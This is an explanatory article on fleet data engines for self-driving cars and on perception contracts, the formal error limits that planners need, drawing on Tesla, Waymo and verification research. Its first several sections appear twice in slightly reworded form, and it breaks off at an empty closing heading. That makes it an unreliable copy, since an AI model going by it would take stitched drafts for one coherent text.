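# Fleet data engines: retraining a self-driving car's perception on edge cases found in deployment

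## What a fleet data engine is and what is asked of it

A fleet data engine is a process for improving self-driving software with recordings that the cars make on the road. The cars pick out moments that their current software handled badly or had rarely encountered, and send them to the developer. Engineers label the recordings, retrain the model on them, test the new version and install it across the fleet, and the cars start collecting again. Some companies call this cycle a data flywheel. In *Dataset Safety in Autonomous Driving*, Abbaspour, Patil and colleagues (2025) list Tesla, Aurora, Momenta and Rivian among the companies with such a pipeline, and expect it to produce "a progressively improving model and dataset".

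Much of this work goes into perception, the part of the driving software that turns sensor readings into estimates of what is around the car, such as a pedestrian 20 metres ahead, a red light or the edge of a lane. Another part, prediction, estimates where other road users will go next. The planner uses both to choose how the car should move. It has no other information about the street, so if perception misses a pedestrian, the planner won't account for them.

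Developers need the fleet because edge cases are rare. An edge case is a situation that the current model handles badly or has hardly seen in training. *Data-Centric Evolution in Autonomous Driving* (Li, Shao and colleagues, 2024) cites a very rough estimate that covering them all would take about a trillion miles of driving data. The definition depends on the model, so a situation stops being an edge case once a new version handles it reliably, and the list changes with every release.

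### Once round the loop with a hidden stop sign

Stop signs are red, octagonal and meant to be noticed, but they can still be hard for computer vision to detect because construction workers wave them, school buses carry them and trees grow over them. Andrej Karpathy, then head of AI at Tesla, used overgrown stop signs as an example in a February 2020 talk. The steps below follow the summary in *Tracking the Elusive Stop Sign*.

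The loop starts with a noticeable failure in a deployed model. Tesla's engineers saw that the box their model drew around a sign flickered on and off when the sign was behind foliage. Flicker is a useful symptom because people can spot it without knowing the right answer. A real sign does not come and go several times a second, so some of those frames must be wrong.

This is a problem for the planner because braking takes distance. A car at 50 km/h needs about 48 metres to stop at a gentle 2 m/s². If the detection only settles at 20 metres, the car has to brake hard, at nearly 5 m/s², or run the sign. So the planner needs a steady detection from far enough away. A perception contract states such a requirement as a limit on perception's error under stated conditions.

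The engineers then needed more examples, so they trained a detector for half-hidden stop signs on images they already had, sent it to the fleet, and had the cars return similar images. A rule or small classifier that decides what a car records and sends back is called a trigger. This one brought in tens of thousands of new images.

The collected images then need labels. A person can draw the boxes, or a large model that is too slow to run in a car can do it offline. Unlike the model in the car, the offline model can use frames from later in the recording. A sign that looks like a red smudge among leaves at 60 metres is clear at 10, so the offline model can apply the label from the near frame to the far ones. Tesla's team retrained on the enlarged set and put the improved detector into HydraNet, the software that combined the 48 neural networks of Autopilot, the company's driver-assistance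 system, into one labelled view of the road.

Before release, engineers check that the new version does better on leaf-obscured signs it never saw in training, and no worse on unobstructed signs or anything else. They then send it out to the fleet and wait for the next problem to appear.

Tesla made the idea and the name known in talks between 2019 and 2021. By the last one, Karpathy's keynote at a workshop of the CVPR computer-vision conference, the loop had become routine. According to Dynamically Typed's *Karpathy on Tesla Autopilot at CVPR'21*, Tesla's cars were running 221 hand-written triggers, and the team turned wrong predictions into unit tests, small fixed checks to run on later versions. Models first ran in the car without controlling it, which is called shadow mode. After seven rounds, the dataset held six billion labelled objects in one million ten-second videos.

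Those videos come to about 2,800 hours of driving. The fleet had about a million cars at the time, and if each drove an hour a day, the fleet covered that much every four minutes. With so much driving available, almost everything depended on which small fraction of it to keep.

### Waymo's version

*10 AI Lessons from Driving 200+ Million Fully Autonomous Miles*, an August 2026 post by Alphabet's robotaxi company Waymo, describes what Waymo calls an automated data flywheel. Automated systems and feedback from riders and local communities flag moments worth examining. Auto-labelling models categorise the data, Waymo retrains, and the new version must pass simulation and then the company's safety framework. One of the flagging systems is the Critic, a model that grades driving on the road and in simulation, on criteria ranging from obeying traffic law to how the braking feels.

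Waymo's earlier post, *Demonstrably Safe AI For Autonomous Driving* (December 2025), describes a loop with one more step. After the Critic flags poor driving, Waymo generates a better alternative and trains on it. This loop therefore corrects how the car drives as well as what it detects, whereas the stop-sign loop corrected a detector.

Waymo says it has a Critic because without a good one the Driver, its name for the driving software, risks "grading its own homework." The worry is sensible, but the design only partly addresses it. The company built the Driver, the Critic and the simulator on the same underlying model, so a blind spot in that model could get past all three. The reports from riders and communities do not depend on the model, so they may matter more than their small place in the description suggests.

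### The size of the two fleets

Tesla has by far the larger fleet. It has delivered more than 10 million cars, and at the end of September 2026 it had 1.74 million active subscriptions to FSD (Supervised), its most capable driver-assistance software, according to 苏 (2026) in *特斯拉加速切割“旧故事”，马斯克回应“FSD入华”*, a Tencent article on the company's quarterly results. Three months earlier Tesla had reported 1.48 million. By November 2026, Tesla owners had driven more than 27.5 billion kilometres (about 17 billion miles) with driver assistance on, according to a Tesla announcement reposted by 新浪汽车 (2026) as *特斯拉：截至2026年11月，特斯拉辅助驾驶已陪伴全球车主行驶超275亿公里*. That is around two percent of the trillion-mile estimate above.

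Waymo had about 4,000 cars in October 2026, according to DiMauro (2026) in *Waymo plans to quintuple its fleet*. It operated in 15 US cities and reportedly planned to have 8,000 cars by the end of 2026 and 20,000 a year later, according to Claims Journal's *Waymo Plans to Quintuple Fleet To 20,000, According to Reports* (2026). Through June 2026, Waymo counted 271.3 million miles with no human driver. In September, it provided 1,528,823 driverless rides in California, according to state data cited by Hubbard (2026) in *Waymo’s California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up*. Nearly half the miles there were driven without a passenger, but the cars record the street equally well on those miles.

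The ratio of 17 billion to 271 million is about 60 to 1, but it is a misleading measure of useful experience. Carscoops noted in May 2026 that Tesla customers' cars still need a fully attentive driver. When that driver takes over, the cameras record the results of a human's decisions instead of what would have followed from the software's mistake. Waymo argues that driving with nobody at the wheel reveals situations that human supervisors unconsciously resolve. Waymo has a commercial interest in that argument, but the basic point seems right.

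Tesla has some driverless miles of its own, but it is unclear how many. The Tencent article gives a total of nearly 2 million miles at the end of September. On 2 December Tesla announced that its robotaxis had driven 10 million autonomous miles, but Kothari, in *Tesla Robotaxis Have Surpassed 10 Million Autonomous Miles*, could not establish whether that total includes supervised driving. The driverless total would have had to grow by about 20 percent a week to go from 2 million to 10 million in nine weeks. This is possible, since Tesla claims double-digit weekly growth, but counting supervised miles would also explain the jump.

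### How an update changes what the cameras record

A car's driving decisions affect what its camera records next. Suppose a car is travelling at 50 km/h and is 50 metres from a crossing when a pedestrian steps off the kerb. The old planner starts braking about 24 metres from the crossing, at 4 m/s², while the new one starts about 48 metres from it, at 2 m/s². Both stop in time. Three seconds after the pedestrian steps off the kerb, the pedestrian is in the middle of the road, and the car is 11 metres from the crossing under the old planner and 17 metres under the new one. The pedestrian therefore appears about a third smaller in the camera image under the new planner.

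The perception model in this example has not changed, but the frames it now receives at the critical moment differ from the ones engineers collected, labelled and tested it on, because those came from cars that braked late. This is a distribution shift, a change in how often different situations occur compared with the data a model was trained or tested on. The shift here is mild and perhaps helpful, since the car is moving more slowly. Other shifts could put the car at distances or angles where perception is weak.

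A perception update can also change perception's own later inputs, even when the planner is unchanged. If the car detects pedestrians sooner, the planner brakes sooner. If it detects the hidden stop sign it used to roll past, it stops at the line and has to judge cross traffic from a standstill, which it had seldom done at that junction before.

Changes of this kind are common in the industry. In *A Peek into Tesla's Autonomous Future*, Elluswamy (2025), Tesla's vice president of AI, gives braking earlier or later as an example of a choice that is hard to write into code. He also describes replaying an old incident, in which the car had come too close to a pedestrian, with a newer network in control. The newer network starts moving the car aside much earlier, as soon as the pedestrian emerges from behind a parked car. This is safer, and it also means the cameras film the rest of the encounter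 from a different position.

Recorded driving cannot show this, because the model's outputs do not change what happens next in the recording. Waymo compares this kind of test, called open-loop, to stepping into a video replay, where the traffic moves but does not react to the car. In a closed loop, on a road or in a simulator, the outputs change the car's motion and therefore its later inputs. Elluswamy warns that a model's open-loop performance "might look amazing" and still not carry over to how the car drives. He gives no reasons in the talk, but the pedestrian example is one plausible mechanism.

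### Two views of what the loop achieves

On one view, each pass through the loop improves the perception that the planner relies on. Leaves cover stop signs regardless of how the car brakes, so a model that has learned to detect leafy signs will still detect them at a slightly different approach speed. The data also accumulates, so version eight trains on the edge cases that versions one to seven found, and engineers can replay every old failure to test it. If each update changes the driving only a little, the resulting shift in what the car sees should be small compared with the improvement in perception.

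On the other view, each repair targets the previous version of the software. The recordings come from situations that the old version's driving led to, and they were selected by triggers designed around its known weaknesses. A new release changes both the situations and the weaknesses, so the developer has good evidence about the version it replaced but much less about the one now on the road. The developer can keep fixing real failures indefinitely without ever being able to show that perception's error stays within the limit the planner needs.

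I don't think these views disagree about the mechanism. They disagree about size: how much a release repairs, against how much it moves.

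## What a fleet data engine is and what is asked of it

A fleet data engine is a process for improving self-driving car software with recordings the cars make on the road. The cars pick out moments that their software handled badly or had rarely encountered, and send them to the developer. Engineers label the recordings, retrain the model on them, test the new version and install it across the fleet, and the cars start collecting again. Some companies call this cycle a data flywheel. In *Dataset Safety in Autonomous Driving*, Abbaspour, Patil and colleagues (2025) list Tesla, Aurora, Momenta and Rivian among the companies with such a pipeline, which they expect to produce "a progressively improving model and dataset".

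Much of this work goes into perception, the part of the driving software that turns sensor readings into estimates of what is around the car, such as a pedestrian 20 metres ahead, a red light or the edge of a lane. A second part, prediction, estimates where other road users will go next. The planner uses both to decide how the car should move. It has no other information about the street, so if perception misses a pedestrian, the planner chooses a path as if that person were not there.

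Developers need the fleet to collect edge cases, which are rare situations that the current model handles badly or has hardly seen in training. *Data-Centric Evolution in Autonomous Driving* (Li, Shao and colleagues, 2024) cites a very rough estimate that covering all of them would take about a trillion miles of driving data. A situation stops being an edge case once a new version of the model handles it reliably, so the list changes with every release.

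### Once round the loop with a hidden stop sign

Stop signs are harder for computer vision than their bold red color and fixed shape suggest, because construction workers wave them, school buses carry them and trees grow over them. Andrej Karpathy, then head of AI at Tesla, used the overgrown ones as an example in a February 2020 talk. The account of Tesla's work here follows the summary in *Tracking the Elusive Stop Sign*.

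The loop starts when a deployed model fails in a way someone can notice. Tesla's engineers noticed flicker, where the box the model draws around a detected sign kept appearing and vanishing when the sign stood behind foliage. Flicker is a useful symptom because people can spot it without knowing the right answer. A real sign does not come and go several times a second, so the model must be wrong in some of those frames.

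This is a problem for the planner because braking takes distance. A car at 50 km/h needs about 48 metres to stop at a gentle 2 m/s². If the detection only settles at 20 metres, the car has to either brake hard, at nearly 5 m/s², or run the sign. So the planner needs a steady detection from far enough away. A perception contract is a requirement like this written as a limit on perception's error under stated conditions.

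The engineers then needed more examples. They trained a detector for half-hidden stop signs on images they already had and sent it to the fleet, and the cars returned tens of thousands of similar images. A rule or small classifier like this, which decides what a car records and sends back, is called a trigger.

The collected frames then have to be labelled, either by people who draw the boxes or by a large model that runs offline because it is too slow to run in a car. Unlike the model in the car, the offline model can use frames from later in the recording. A sign that looks like a red smudge among leaves at 60 metres is clear at 10 metres, and the label from the near frame can be applied to the far ones. Tesla's team retrained the detector on the enlarged set and put the improved version into HydraNet, the software that combined the 48 neural networks of Autopilot, Tesla's driver-assistance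 system, into one labelled view of the road.

Before releasing a new version, engineers test that it does better on signs partly covered by leaves that it never saw in training, and that it has not got worse at plain signs or anything else. If it passes, it goes out to the fleet, and the engineers wait for the next symptom.

Tesla made the idea and the name known in talks between 2019 and 2021. The loop was routine by Karpathy's 2021 keynote at a workshop of the CVPR computer-vision conference. According to Dynamically Typed's *Karpathy on Tesla Autopilot at CVPR'21*, Tesla's cars were running 221 hand-written triggers, and the team turned wrong predictions into unit tests, small fixed checks to run on later versions. Models first ran in shadow mode, in the car but without control of it. After seven rounds, the dataset held six billion labelled objects in one million ten-second videos.

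Those videos come to about 2,800 hours of driving. The fleet had about a million cars at the time, and if each drove an hour a day, together they drove that much every four minutes on average. Driving was plentiful, so the results depended almost entirely on choosing which of it to keep.

### Waymo's version

*10 AI Lessons from Driving 200+ Million Fully Autonomous Miles*, an August 2026 post by Alphabet's robotaxi company Waymo, describes what Waymo calls an automated data flywheel. Automated systems and feedback from riders and local communities flag moments worth examining. Auto-labelling models categorise the data, Waymo retrains on it, and the new version must pass simulation and then the company's safety framework. One of the flagging systems is the Critic, a model that grades driving on the road and in simulation on everything from obeying traffic law to how the braking feels.

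Waymo's earlier post, *Demonstrably Safe AI For Autonomous Driving* (December 2025), describes one more step. After the Critic flags poor driving, Waymo generates a better alternative and trains on that. This loop therefore corrects how the car drives as well as what it detects, whereas the stop-sign loop corrected a detector.

Waymo says it needs a good Critic because without one the Driver, its name for the driving software, risks "grading its own homework." The worry is sensible, but the design only partly addresses it. Waymo built the Driver, the Critic and the simulator on the same underlying model, so a blind spot in that model could affect all three. Reports from riders and communities do not depend on the model, so they may matter more than their modest place in the description suggests.

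### The size of the two fleets

Tesla has by far the larger fleet. It has delivered more than 10 million cars, and at the end of September 2026 it had 1.74 million active subscriptions to FSD (Supervised), its most capable driver-assistance software, according to 苏 (2026), in *特斯拉加速切割“旧故事”，马斯克回应“FSD入华”*, a Tencent article on the company's quarterly results. Three months earlier Tesla had reported 1.48 million. 新浪汽车's *特斯拉：截至2026年11月，特斯拉辅助驾驶已陪伴全球车主行驶超275亿公里* (2026), a repost of a Tesla announcement, gives the newest distance figure, more than 27.5 billion kilometres (about 17 billion miles) with driver assistance on. That is around two percent of the trillion-mile estimate above.

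*Waymo plans to quintuple its fleet* (DiMauro, 2026) reports that Waymo had about 4,000 cars in October 2026. The company operates in 15 US cities and reportedly plans to have 8,000 cars by the end of 2026 and 20,000 a year later, according to Claims Journal's *Waymo Plans to Quintuple Fleet To 20,000, According to Reports* (2026). Waymo counted 271.3 million miles with no human driver through June 2026. *Waymo’s California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up* (Hubbard, 2026) cites state data showing 1,528,823 driverless rides in California in September. Nearly half the miles there are driven without a passenger, but the cars record the street just as well when empty.

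The ratio of 17 billion to 271 million, about 60 to 1, is misleading as a measure of useful experience. Carscoops noted in May 2026 that Tesla customers' cars still need a fully attentive driver. When that driver takes over, the software's mistake is cut short, and what the cameras record afterwards results from a human's decisions. Waymo argues that driving with nobody at the wheel reveals situations that human supervisors unconsciously smooth over. Waymo has a commercial interest in that argument, but the basic point seems right.

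Tesla has some driverless miles of its own, though how many is unclear. 苏 puts the total at nearly 2 million miles at the end of September. On 2 December the company announced 10 million autonomous miles for its robotaxis, but Kothari, in *Tesla Robotaxis Have Surpassed 10 Million Autonomous Miles*, could not establish whether that figure includes supervised driving. If it doesn't, the driverless total grew by about 20 percent a week for nine weeks. This is possible, since Tesla claims double-digit weekly growth, but including supervised miles would also explain the jump.

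### How an update changes what the cameras record

How a car drives affects what its cameras record. Suppose a pedestrian steps off the kerb when a car doing 50 km/h is 50 metres from the crossing. The car's old planner would wait, then brake at 4 m/s² from about 24 metres out. Its new planner would brake at 2 m/s² from about 48 metres out. Both would stop the car in time. Three seconds after the pedestrian steps off the kerb and is in the middle of the road, the car would be 11 metres from the crossing with the old planner and 17 metres from it with the new one, so the pedestrian would appear about a third smaller in the new planner's camera images.

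The perception model in this example has not changed, but the frames it must handle at the critical moment differ from the frames engineers collected, labelled and tested it on, because those came from cars that braked late. This is a distribution shift, a change in how often different situations occur compared with a model's training or test data. The shift here is mild, and perhaps even helpful, since the car is moving more slowly. Other shifts could put the car at distances or angles where perception is weak.

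A repair to perception can also alter perception's own later inputs, because it changes how the car drives. If an update detects pedestrians sooner, an unchanged planner brakes sooner. If it detects a hidden stop sign that the car used to roll past, the car halts at the line and has to judge cross traffic from a standstill, which it had seldom done at that junction.

Changes of this kind are common in the industry. In *A Peek into Tesla's Autonomous Future*, Elluswamy (2025), Tesla's vice president of AI, gives braking earlier or later as an example of a choice that is hard to write into code. He also describes replaying an old incident, in which the car had come a bit too close to a pedestrian, with a newer network in control. The newer network starts moving aside much earlier, as soon as the pedestrian emerges from behind a car. This is safer, and it also means the cameras film the rest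 of the encounter from a different place.

Recorded driving cannot show this, because in an open-loop test the model runs on a recording and its outputs do not change what happens next. Waymo compares it to stepping into a video replay, where the traffic moves but does not react to the car. In a closed loop, whether on a road or in a simulator, the outputs change the car's motion and therefore its later inputs. Elluswamy warns that a model's open-loop performance "might look amazing" without carrying over to how the car drives. He does not explain why in the talk, but the pedestrian example is one plausible mechanism.

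### Two views of what the loop achieves

On one view, each turn of the loop repairs part of the perception that the planner relies on. Leaves cover stop signs however the car brakes, so a model that has learned to detect leaf-covered signs should still detect them at a slightly different approach speed. The data also accumulates, so version eight trains on the edge cases collected with versions one to seven, and engineers can replay every old failure to test it. If each update changes the driving only a little, the resulting shift in the car's inputs should be small compared with the repair.

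On the other view, each repair targets the previous version of the software. The recordings describe situations that the old software got into, filtered through triggers designed around its known weaknesses. A release changes both the situations and the weaknesses, so the developer has good evidence about the old version and much less about the one now on the road. It can keep fixing real failures indefinitely without ever being able to promise that perception's error stays within the limit the planner needs.

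The two views share the same mechanism and differ mostly over how many failures a release fixes and how many it only moves elsewhere. In principle, a developer can test this by predicting from test data, before a release, how often perception will break its limits, then measuring the same rate on fresh driving by the new version. If the two numbers agree release after release, or the gap between them shrinks, the first view looks right, and more so if old failures stay fixed and new kinds turn up less often per million miles. The second view would be favoured by a gap that never closes, failures that return in a slightly altered form, or scores on recorded data that keep rising while the driving stays the same.

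A rise in errors after a release may just come from unfamiliar roads, because fleets also expand to new places for reasons unrelated to updates. Waymo keeps adding cities, and Tesla's FSD is now available in nine EU countries. A clean comparison runs the old and new software over the same roads in the same weeks.

At Tesla, a single network now takes in video and outputs steering and acceleration. Elluswamy says that it no longer performs explicit perception of vehicles or road boundaries, and he calls the old interface between perception and planning "very ill-defined" and prone to losing information. The network can still produce such estimates on request, but the car does not steer by them, so a limit on their error guarantees less. Waymo keeps explicit objects and road elements inside its model, partly so that a separate layer can check the planned path against them. Perception error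 is therefore more clearly defined for a Waymo than for a Tesla, but the worry about updates that change the car's own inputs applies equally to both.

Crash statistics cannot show whether any one release drives well. Waymo reports 82 percent fewer injury-causing crashes than its human benchmark, which is strong evidence that the whole system, averaged over many versions, drives well. But its figures imply only about three crashes with serious injuries in 271.3 million miles. At the 4 million miles a week that Waymo gave in early 2026, such a crash would happen about once every five months, and a new version may well replace the old one before the next. Crashes with any injury are more common, at 0.67 per million miles, or roughly eleven a month at that mileage. A release that doubled this rate would be noticed fairly soon, but an increase of a fifth would be hard to tell from ordinary monthly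 variation. To catch a change that small, the developer has to measure perception's errors directly, against limits set beforehand.

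## Writing down what the planner needs from perception

A limit on perception's error has to be based on the planner, because an error that is harmless with one planner can cause a crash with another. Nautilus' *How to Guarantee the Safety of Autonomous Vehicles* explains the idea with an unreliable speedometer. A driver who knows that it is never off by more than 5 miles per hour can avoid speeding by keeping the needle 5 below the speed limit. This works without knowing the exact error, as long as the bound holds.

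A perception contract applies this to a car's cameras. Sayan Mitra's group at the University of Illinois Urbana-Champaign did most of the research described here. The definition below follows *Refining Perception Contracts* (Li, Yang and colleagues, 2023). Let x be the true state of the car and its surroundings, such as its speed and its distance to the car in front, and let e be the environment, such as fog or the angle of the sun. Perception is a function h that produces an estimate h(x, e). For each true state x, the contract M gives a set M(x) of estimates, usually a range around a central value. The contract must meet two requirements over a stated range of states and environments.

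The first is conformance, which requires h(x, e) to lie inside M(x) for every x and e in the stated range. The second is sufficiency, which the paper calls correctness. It requires the car to stay safe when M replaces perception, so that at each moment the planner may receive any estimate in M(x), including the most misleading one.

If both hold, the real car is safe, because the sufficiency check already allowed for every estimate its perception produces. But the stated range must include every state the car can reach, which depends on how the car drives. Li and colleagues therefore start from a deliberately oversized range, though a new planner can still take the car outside it.

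Either requirement is easy to meet alone. Any model conforms if M(x) contains every possible estimate, but no planner can drive on estimates that unconstrained. Shrinking M(x) to the exact truth makes a good planner safe, but then no camera-based model can conform.

### A braking example

Suppose a car is travelling at 15 m/s (54 km/h) towards a stationary obstacle. The car travels 7.5 metres in the half second between the camera frame and the brakes taking hold. Braking at 6 m/s² then takes 15² / (2 × 6) = 18.75 metres, so the car needs 26.25 metres in total to stop.

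Now suppose perception may overestimate the distance by up to 10 percent. When the obstacle is really 26.25 metres away, the estimate could be as high as 28.9, so the planner has to brake as soon as the estimate falls to 28.9 metres to be sure of having enough room. The contract might require that, in daylight on dry roads, the estimate is at most 1.1 × d for any true distance d up to 30 metres. A missed obstacle counts as an infinite estimate and violates the contract. The arithmetic above proves that meeting the contract is enough for the planner to brake in time, but engineers can only find out by measurement whether perception meets it, because that depends on both the model and the world.

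A model that always reported an obstacle 5 metres ahead would satisfy this contract, but the car would never move. A real contract also limits underestimates of distance, mainly so that the car is usable and doesn't brake unnecessarily in front of other traffic.

Then a planner update raises the speed to 18 m/s (65 km/h). The car now travels 9 metres during the delay and 27 while braking, so it needs 36 metres to stop and has to start braking at an estimated 39.6. A 20 percent increase in speed has lengthened the stopping distance by more than a third. The old contract only covered distances up to 30 metres, so perception must now be accurate beyond that range, on obstacles that look 27 percent smaller than they did at 26.25 metres. If the overestimate at the new distance turns out to be 15 percent, the car starts braking when the obstacle is actually 34.4 metres away and hits it at about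 16 km/h, even though the perception model hasn't changed and all its old test results are still true.

The developer could also accept the 15 percent and have the planner brake at an estimated 41.4 metres instead. Contracts often involve this trade, because a looser limit on perception requires earlier braking or a lower speed. It also helps to vary the percentage. *Statistical-Symbolic Verification of Perception-Based Autonomous Systems using State-Dependent Conformal Prediction* (2025) argues that the size of perception's error is often more closely related to the system's state than to time, so the bounds should vary with the state.

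### Lane keeping

The braking contract has one number, but lane keeping needs two: the car's sideways distance from the lane centre and the angle between its heading and the lane. A neural network's errors in these have no simple formula. In 2022, Hsieh, Li and colleagues built a contract-like substitute for such a network in *Verifying Controllers with Vision-based Perception Using Safe Approximate Abstractions*. They simulated an electric cart driving at 2.8 m/s in a 4-metre lane. A network called LaneNet found the lane markings, and a steering controller, which serves as the planner here, acted on the two estimates.

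The researchers divided the cart's possible positions and headings into grids of 40 to 160 cells. Within each cell they fitted the centre of M to LaneNet's actual estimates, including their bias. They then used an optimiser to find the nearest estimate that would make the controller steer the cart further off course, and set the radius of M just short of it. They ran CBMC, a tool that checks a C program for all permitted inputs, on the controller code with M in place of the camera.

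That half is a proof. For the other half, Hsieh and colleagues measured the share of LaneNet's estimates that fell inside M, using at least 300 test images per cell. In several cells of the finest grid, the share was above 90 percent, with a margin of about 6 points for the sample size. The share was lowest around the middle of the lane, where the cart is safest. This is because the requirement was that the cart's tracking error never grow, and when the error is almost zero, nearly any mistake makes it grow. Requiring only that the error stay under a fixed limit removed the problem in the middle, but not where the cart was well off centre and pointing further out, which is where it is in real danger.

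Hsieh and colleagues warn against reading the 90 percent as a probability that the cart is safe. *Conformal Safety Shielding for Imperfect-Perception Agents* (2025) criticises the work more sharply for relying on empirical precision without formal coverage bounds. This criticism is a bit harsh, since Hsieh and colleagues do calculate a lower bound on the true share in each cell. But the bound applies only to images drawn the way they drew theirs, and they cannot convert a 90 percent share into a probability of staying in the lane.

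*Perception Contracts for Safety of ML-Enabled Systems* (Astorga, Hsieh and colleagues, 2023) used decision trees instead of balls, so that M could take more complicated shapes. The trees were learned from 24,144 simulated images. A solver checked each candidate tree for permitted estimates that would break the requirement, and the learner used these counterexamples to try again. For any speed between 2.5 and 3.0 m/s, the researchers found a contract for all 40 regions of the lane. The proof has a small gap, because the solver sometimes returned only false counterexamples and the researchers then accepted the contract. They acknowledge that this is not strictly a proof.

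On new images from 800 simulated drives, the contracts sorted safe from unsafe estimates correctly 99.9 percent of the time in regions where every training image had been safe, and 88.6 percent of the time in the other regions. These figures measure the accuracy of the contracts, not of LaneNet, which steered the cart off the road from some of the worst positions.

One of their images shows why a contract has to cover more than the drive being checked. The cart is in the rightmost of three lanes, but LaneNet detects only two, so the cart holds its heading when it should steer right. This violates the requirement at a higher speed but not at a slow one. Engineers who checked only whether the cart stayed within its limits on the slow drive would pass the image, even though it fails the contract.

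### Landing and flying through gates

In their 2023 paper, Li and colleagues asked under which conditions a contract works if none works under all of them. Their first case was a simulated aircraft landing by camera from 2.3 kilometres out. It had to stay inside a series of shrinking boxes on the way down, while the brightness and the angle of the sun varied.

The researchers sample aircraft positions and lighting conditions, run the real perception code on each, and fit M so that it covers a target share of the estimates. They then compute every path the aircraft could take if perception returned anything in M. If all the paths stay in the boxes, the contract is sufficient. If some paths leave, they split the starting positions into smaller groups, drop the lighting conditions where perception did worst, fit M again, and repeat the check. If every path from some group leaves, they report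 a counterexample.

After 12 rounds, the contract covered 92.4 percent of 40,000 samples, against a target of 90. The lighting conditions that remained in it were counterintuitive. Perception was mostly poor in dim light, as expected, but the sun at a certain angle made up for the dimness. Near normal brightness, sun at that angle caused glare that hid the runway markings.

The proof assumes that the aircraft's perception never leaves M. The real perception left M about once in 13 samples, so Li and colleagues also ran simulations. All 30 landings under the conditions they kept were safe, although one strayed outside the computed paths. This is encouraging but limited evidence, since 30 successes are compatible with a failure rate of up to about 10 percent (at 95 percent confidence). The conditions they had dropped were unsafe, with 8 of 10 landings failing. For another set of starting positions,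 the method found a counterexample, and all 30 simulated landings there failed.

The second case was a drone flying through gates in a photorealistic simulator, with varying fog and light. Its perception was so sensitive to these changes that the researchers lowered the target to 70 percent. After 23 rounds, only a small region around clear, bright conditions remained, and the contract covered 72.4 percent of the samples used for fitting. All 20 test flights in that region stayed within the limits, while 19 of 20 flights outside it did not. On frames from the successful flights, the same contract covered 93.6 percent with the same perception code. That difference is a good reason to ask how someone chose the test frames before trusting a conformance figure.

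*Lyapunov Perception Contracts for Operating Design Domains* (Li, Ji and colleagues, 2025), a follow-up paper, applies the same shrinking procedure to a stronger requirement, that the aircraft converge to within 3.6 metres of its intended path rather than merely stay in bounds. It reports suitable conditions found using simulator images and Google Earth views of Heathrow and O'Hare airports, with changes in brightness and snow. The images are closer to real ones, but the aircraft is still simulated.

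*Stochastic World Models for Verifying Vision-Based Neural Feedback Systems* (2026) instead replaces perception with a learned surrogate, a model that generates the observations a camera system might produce in each state. The verification then bounds everything the surrogate could output, which can prove strong properties of the system with the surrogate in it. But showing that the surrogate covers what the real camera does still depends on samples.

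### Using a contract on the road

A moving car doesn't know the true state x, so it can't look up M(x). It can use the contract in reverse to find which true states are consistent with its estimate. In the braking example, an estimate of 28.9 metres means that the true distance may be as short as 26.25 metres, so the planner should assume that distance.

Sun, Yang and Mitra (2023), in *Learning-based Inverse Perception Contracts and Applications*, used 5,000 samples to train a small neural network to do this on a real quadcopter. Given the drone's state and its estimate of where a landing pad is, the network outputs an ellipsoid that should contain the pad. If the ellipsoid is too big, the drone flies closer and measures again. The drone landed safely in 10 of 10 runs, against 1 of 10 when it followed the same procedure but treated its estimates as exact. This is the only one of these experiments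 on physical hardware.

The ellipsoid missed the pad in a reported 0.19 percent of cases. That figure is hard to reconcile with a test of about 300 measurements, where a single miss would be 0.33 percent. When the researchers changed a camera setting so that images arrived later, the miss rate rose step by step to 11.05 percent, even though the perception algorithm and the room stayed the same. A software update that adds a little delay to a car's camera pipeline could break a contract in the same way.

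*Correcting Learning-based Perception for Safety* (Miao, Darir and Mitra, 2026), the newest of these papers, moves to simulated cars following another vehicle along a lane. A network estimates which true states could have produced each perception output, and the car acts on the riskiest of them. The researchers prove that this keeps the car safe if perception conforms to the contract. They tested 54 combinations of three roads, six kinds of weather and three controllers. All 54 were safe with perfect perception, but with the actual perception, the 45 that were not in clear weather were unsafe. The correction made 33 of those 45 safe, and the cars took only 2.8 percent longer on average.

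Miao and colleagues attribute the other 12 failures to non-conformance, meaning that the true state was not in the set the network inferred. On held-out test data, the set contained the true state 91.2 percent of the time. They add that any method that learns the contract from data would have the same problem, which seems right.

In the paper's table of results, one controller accounts for 9 of the 12 failures, another for 3, and the third for none, a pattern the paper doesn't discuss. All three had the same perception model, the same correction and the same weather. The first controller may steer the car into positions where perception is worse, or it may tolerate perception errors less well. In either case, the failures depend on the controller as well as on perception, so a conformance figure measured with one controller may not hold for another.

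### What collected data can change

In all of these experiments the researchers kept the perception model fixed and fitted the contract, or the permitted conditions, around it. A data engine instead keeps the requirement fixed and retrains the model to try to meet it. The two approaches could be combined. A developer could collect more data in the lighting conditions that Li and colleagues had to drop in the landing study, retrain the model on it, and see whether the permitted region grows.

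Retraining can only change h. The speed, the delay and the definition of a safe outcome come from the rest of the car and from its developers, and together with the brakes they determine how large M can be. If gentle braking requires detecting a stop sign at 48 metres, training on more pictures of leafy stop signs will not reduce that distance to 40. Developers may learn from fleet data that they were wrong about one of these terms. For example, if recordings show that the car can brake at only 4 m/s² on wet roads, it needs 35.6 metres to stop from 15 m/s, so the dry-road contract doesn't apply and the developers need a new contract rather than more training. Where leaves hide the sign until the car is 20 metres away, no model can detect it earlier, so the planner has to slow the car down.

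The planner mostly determines the range of states, while the developer chooses the range of environments. Narrowing the environments, for example by not driving in fog, is often the quickest way to make a contract hold.

Data also helps engineers estimate conformance, though some data is more useful for this than other data. The standard calculation, which Li and colleagues use, needs independent samples from the mix of situations that the car will meet. With 40,000 samples, they could be 99.9 percent confident that the true share of conforming cases was no more than about one percentage point below the measured share. Clips that a trigger picked out because the model struggled are valuable for retraining, but they don't represent ordinary driving, so their failure rate can't be used as the rate on the road. Checking perception against a contract also requires places where special sensors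 can measure the real state, as Astorga and colleagues note, and most cars in a fleet have no such sensors.

A large fleet could easily collect enough frames to support stronger claims than these papers make. About 69,000 independent frames without a violation would show, with 99.9 percent confidence, that violations happen in fewer than 1 frame in 10,000. But at ten frames a second, 1 in 10,000 is a violation about every 17 minutes. Many of those would be harmless. In the braking example, one bad frame delays the brakes by a tenth of a second, in which the car travels 1.5 metres, and a planner with a small reserve can absorb that. Ten bad frames in a row would add 15 metres. So a contract for a real car should probably limit both the size of an error and how long it lasts, and a count of bad frames doesn't measure duration.

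Li and colleagues' guarantee holds only while the mix of situations on the road matches the one they sampled, which they acknowledge is its main limitation. An update may change that mix, so the developer has to measure conformance again after each one.

### What companies have published

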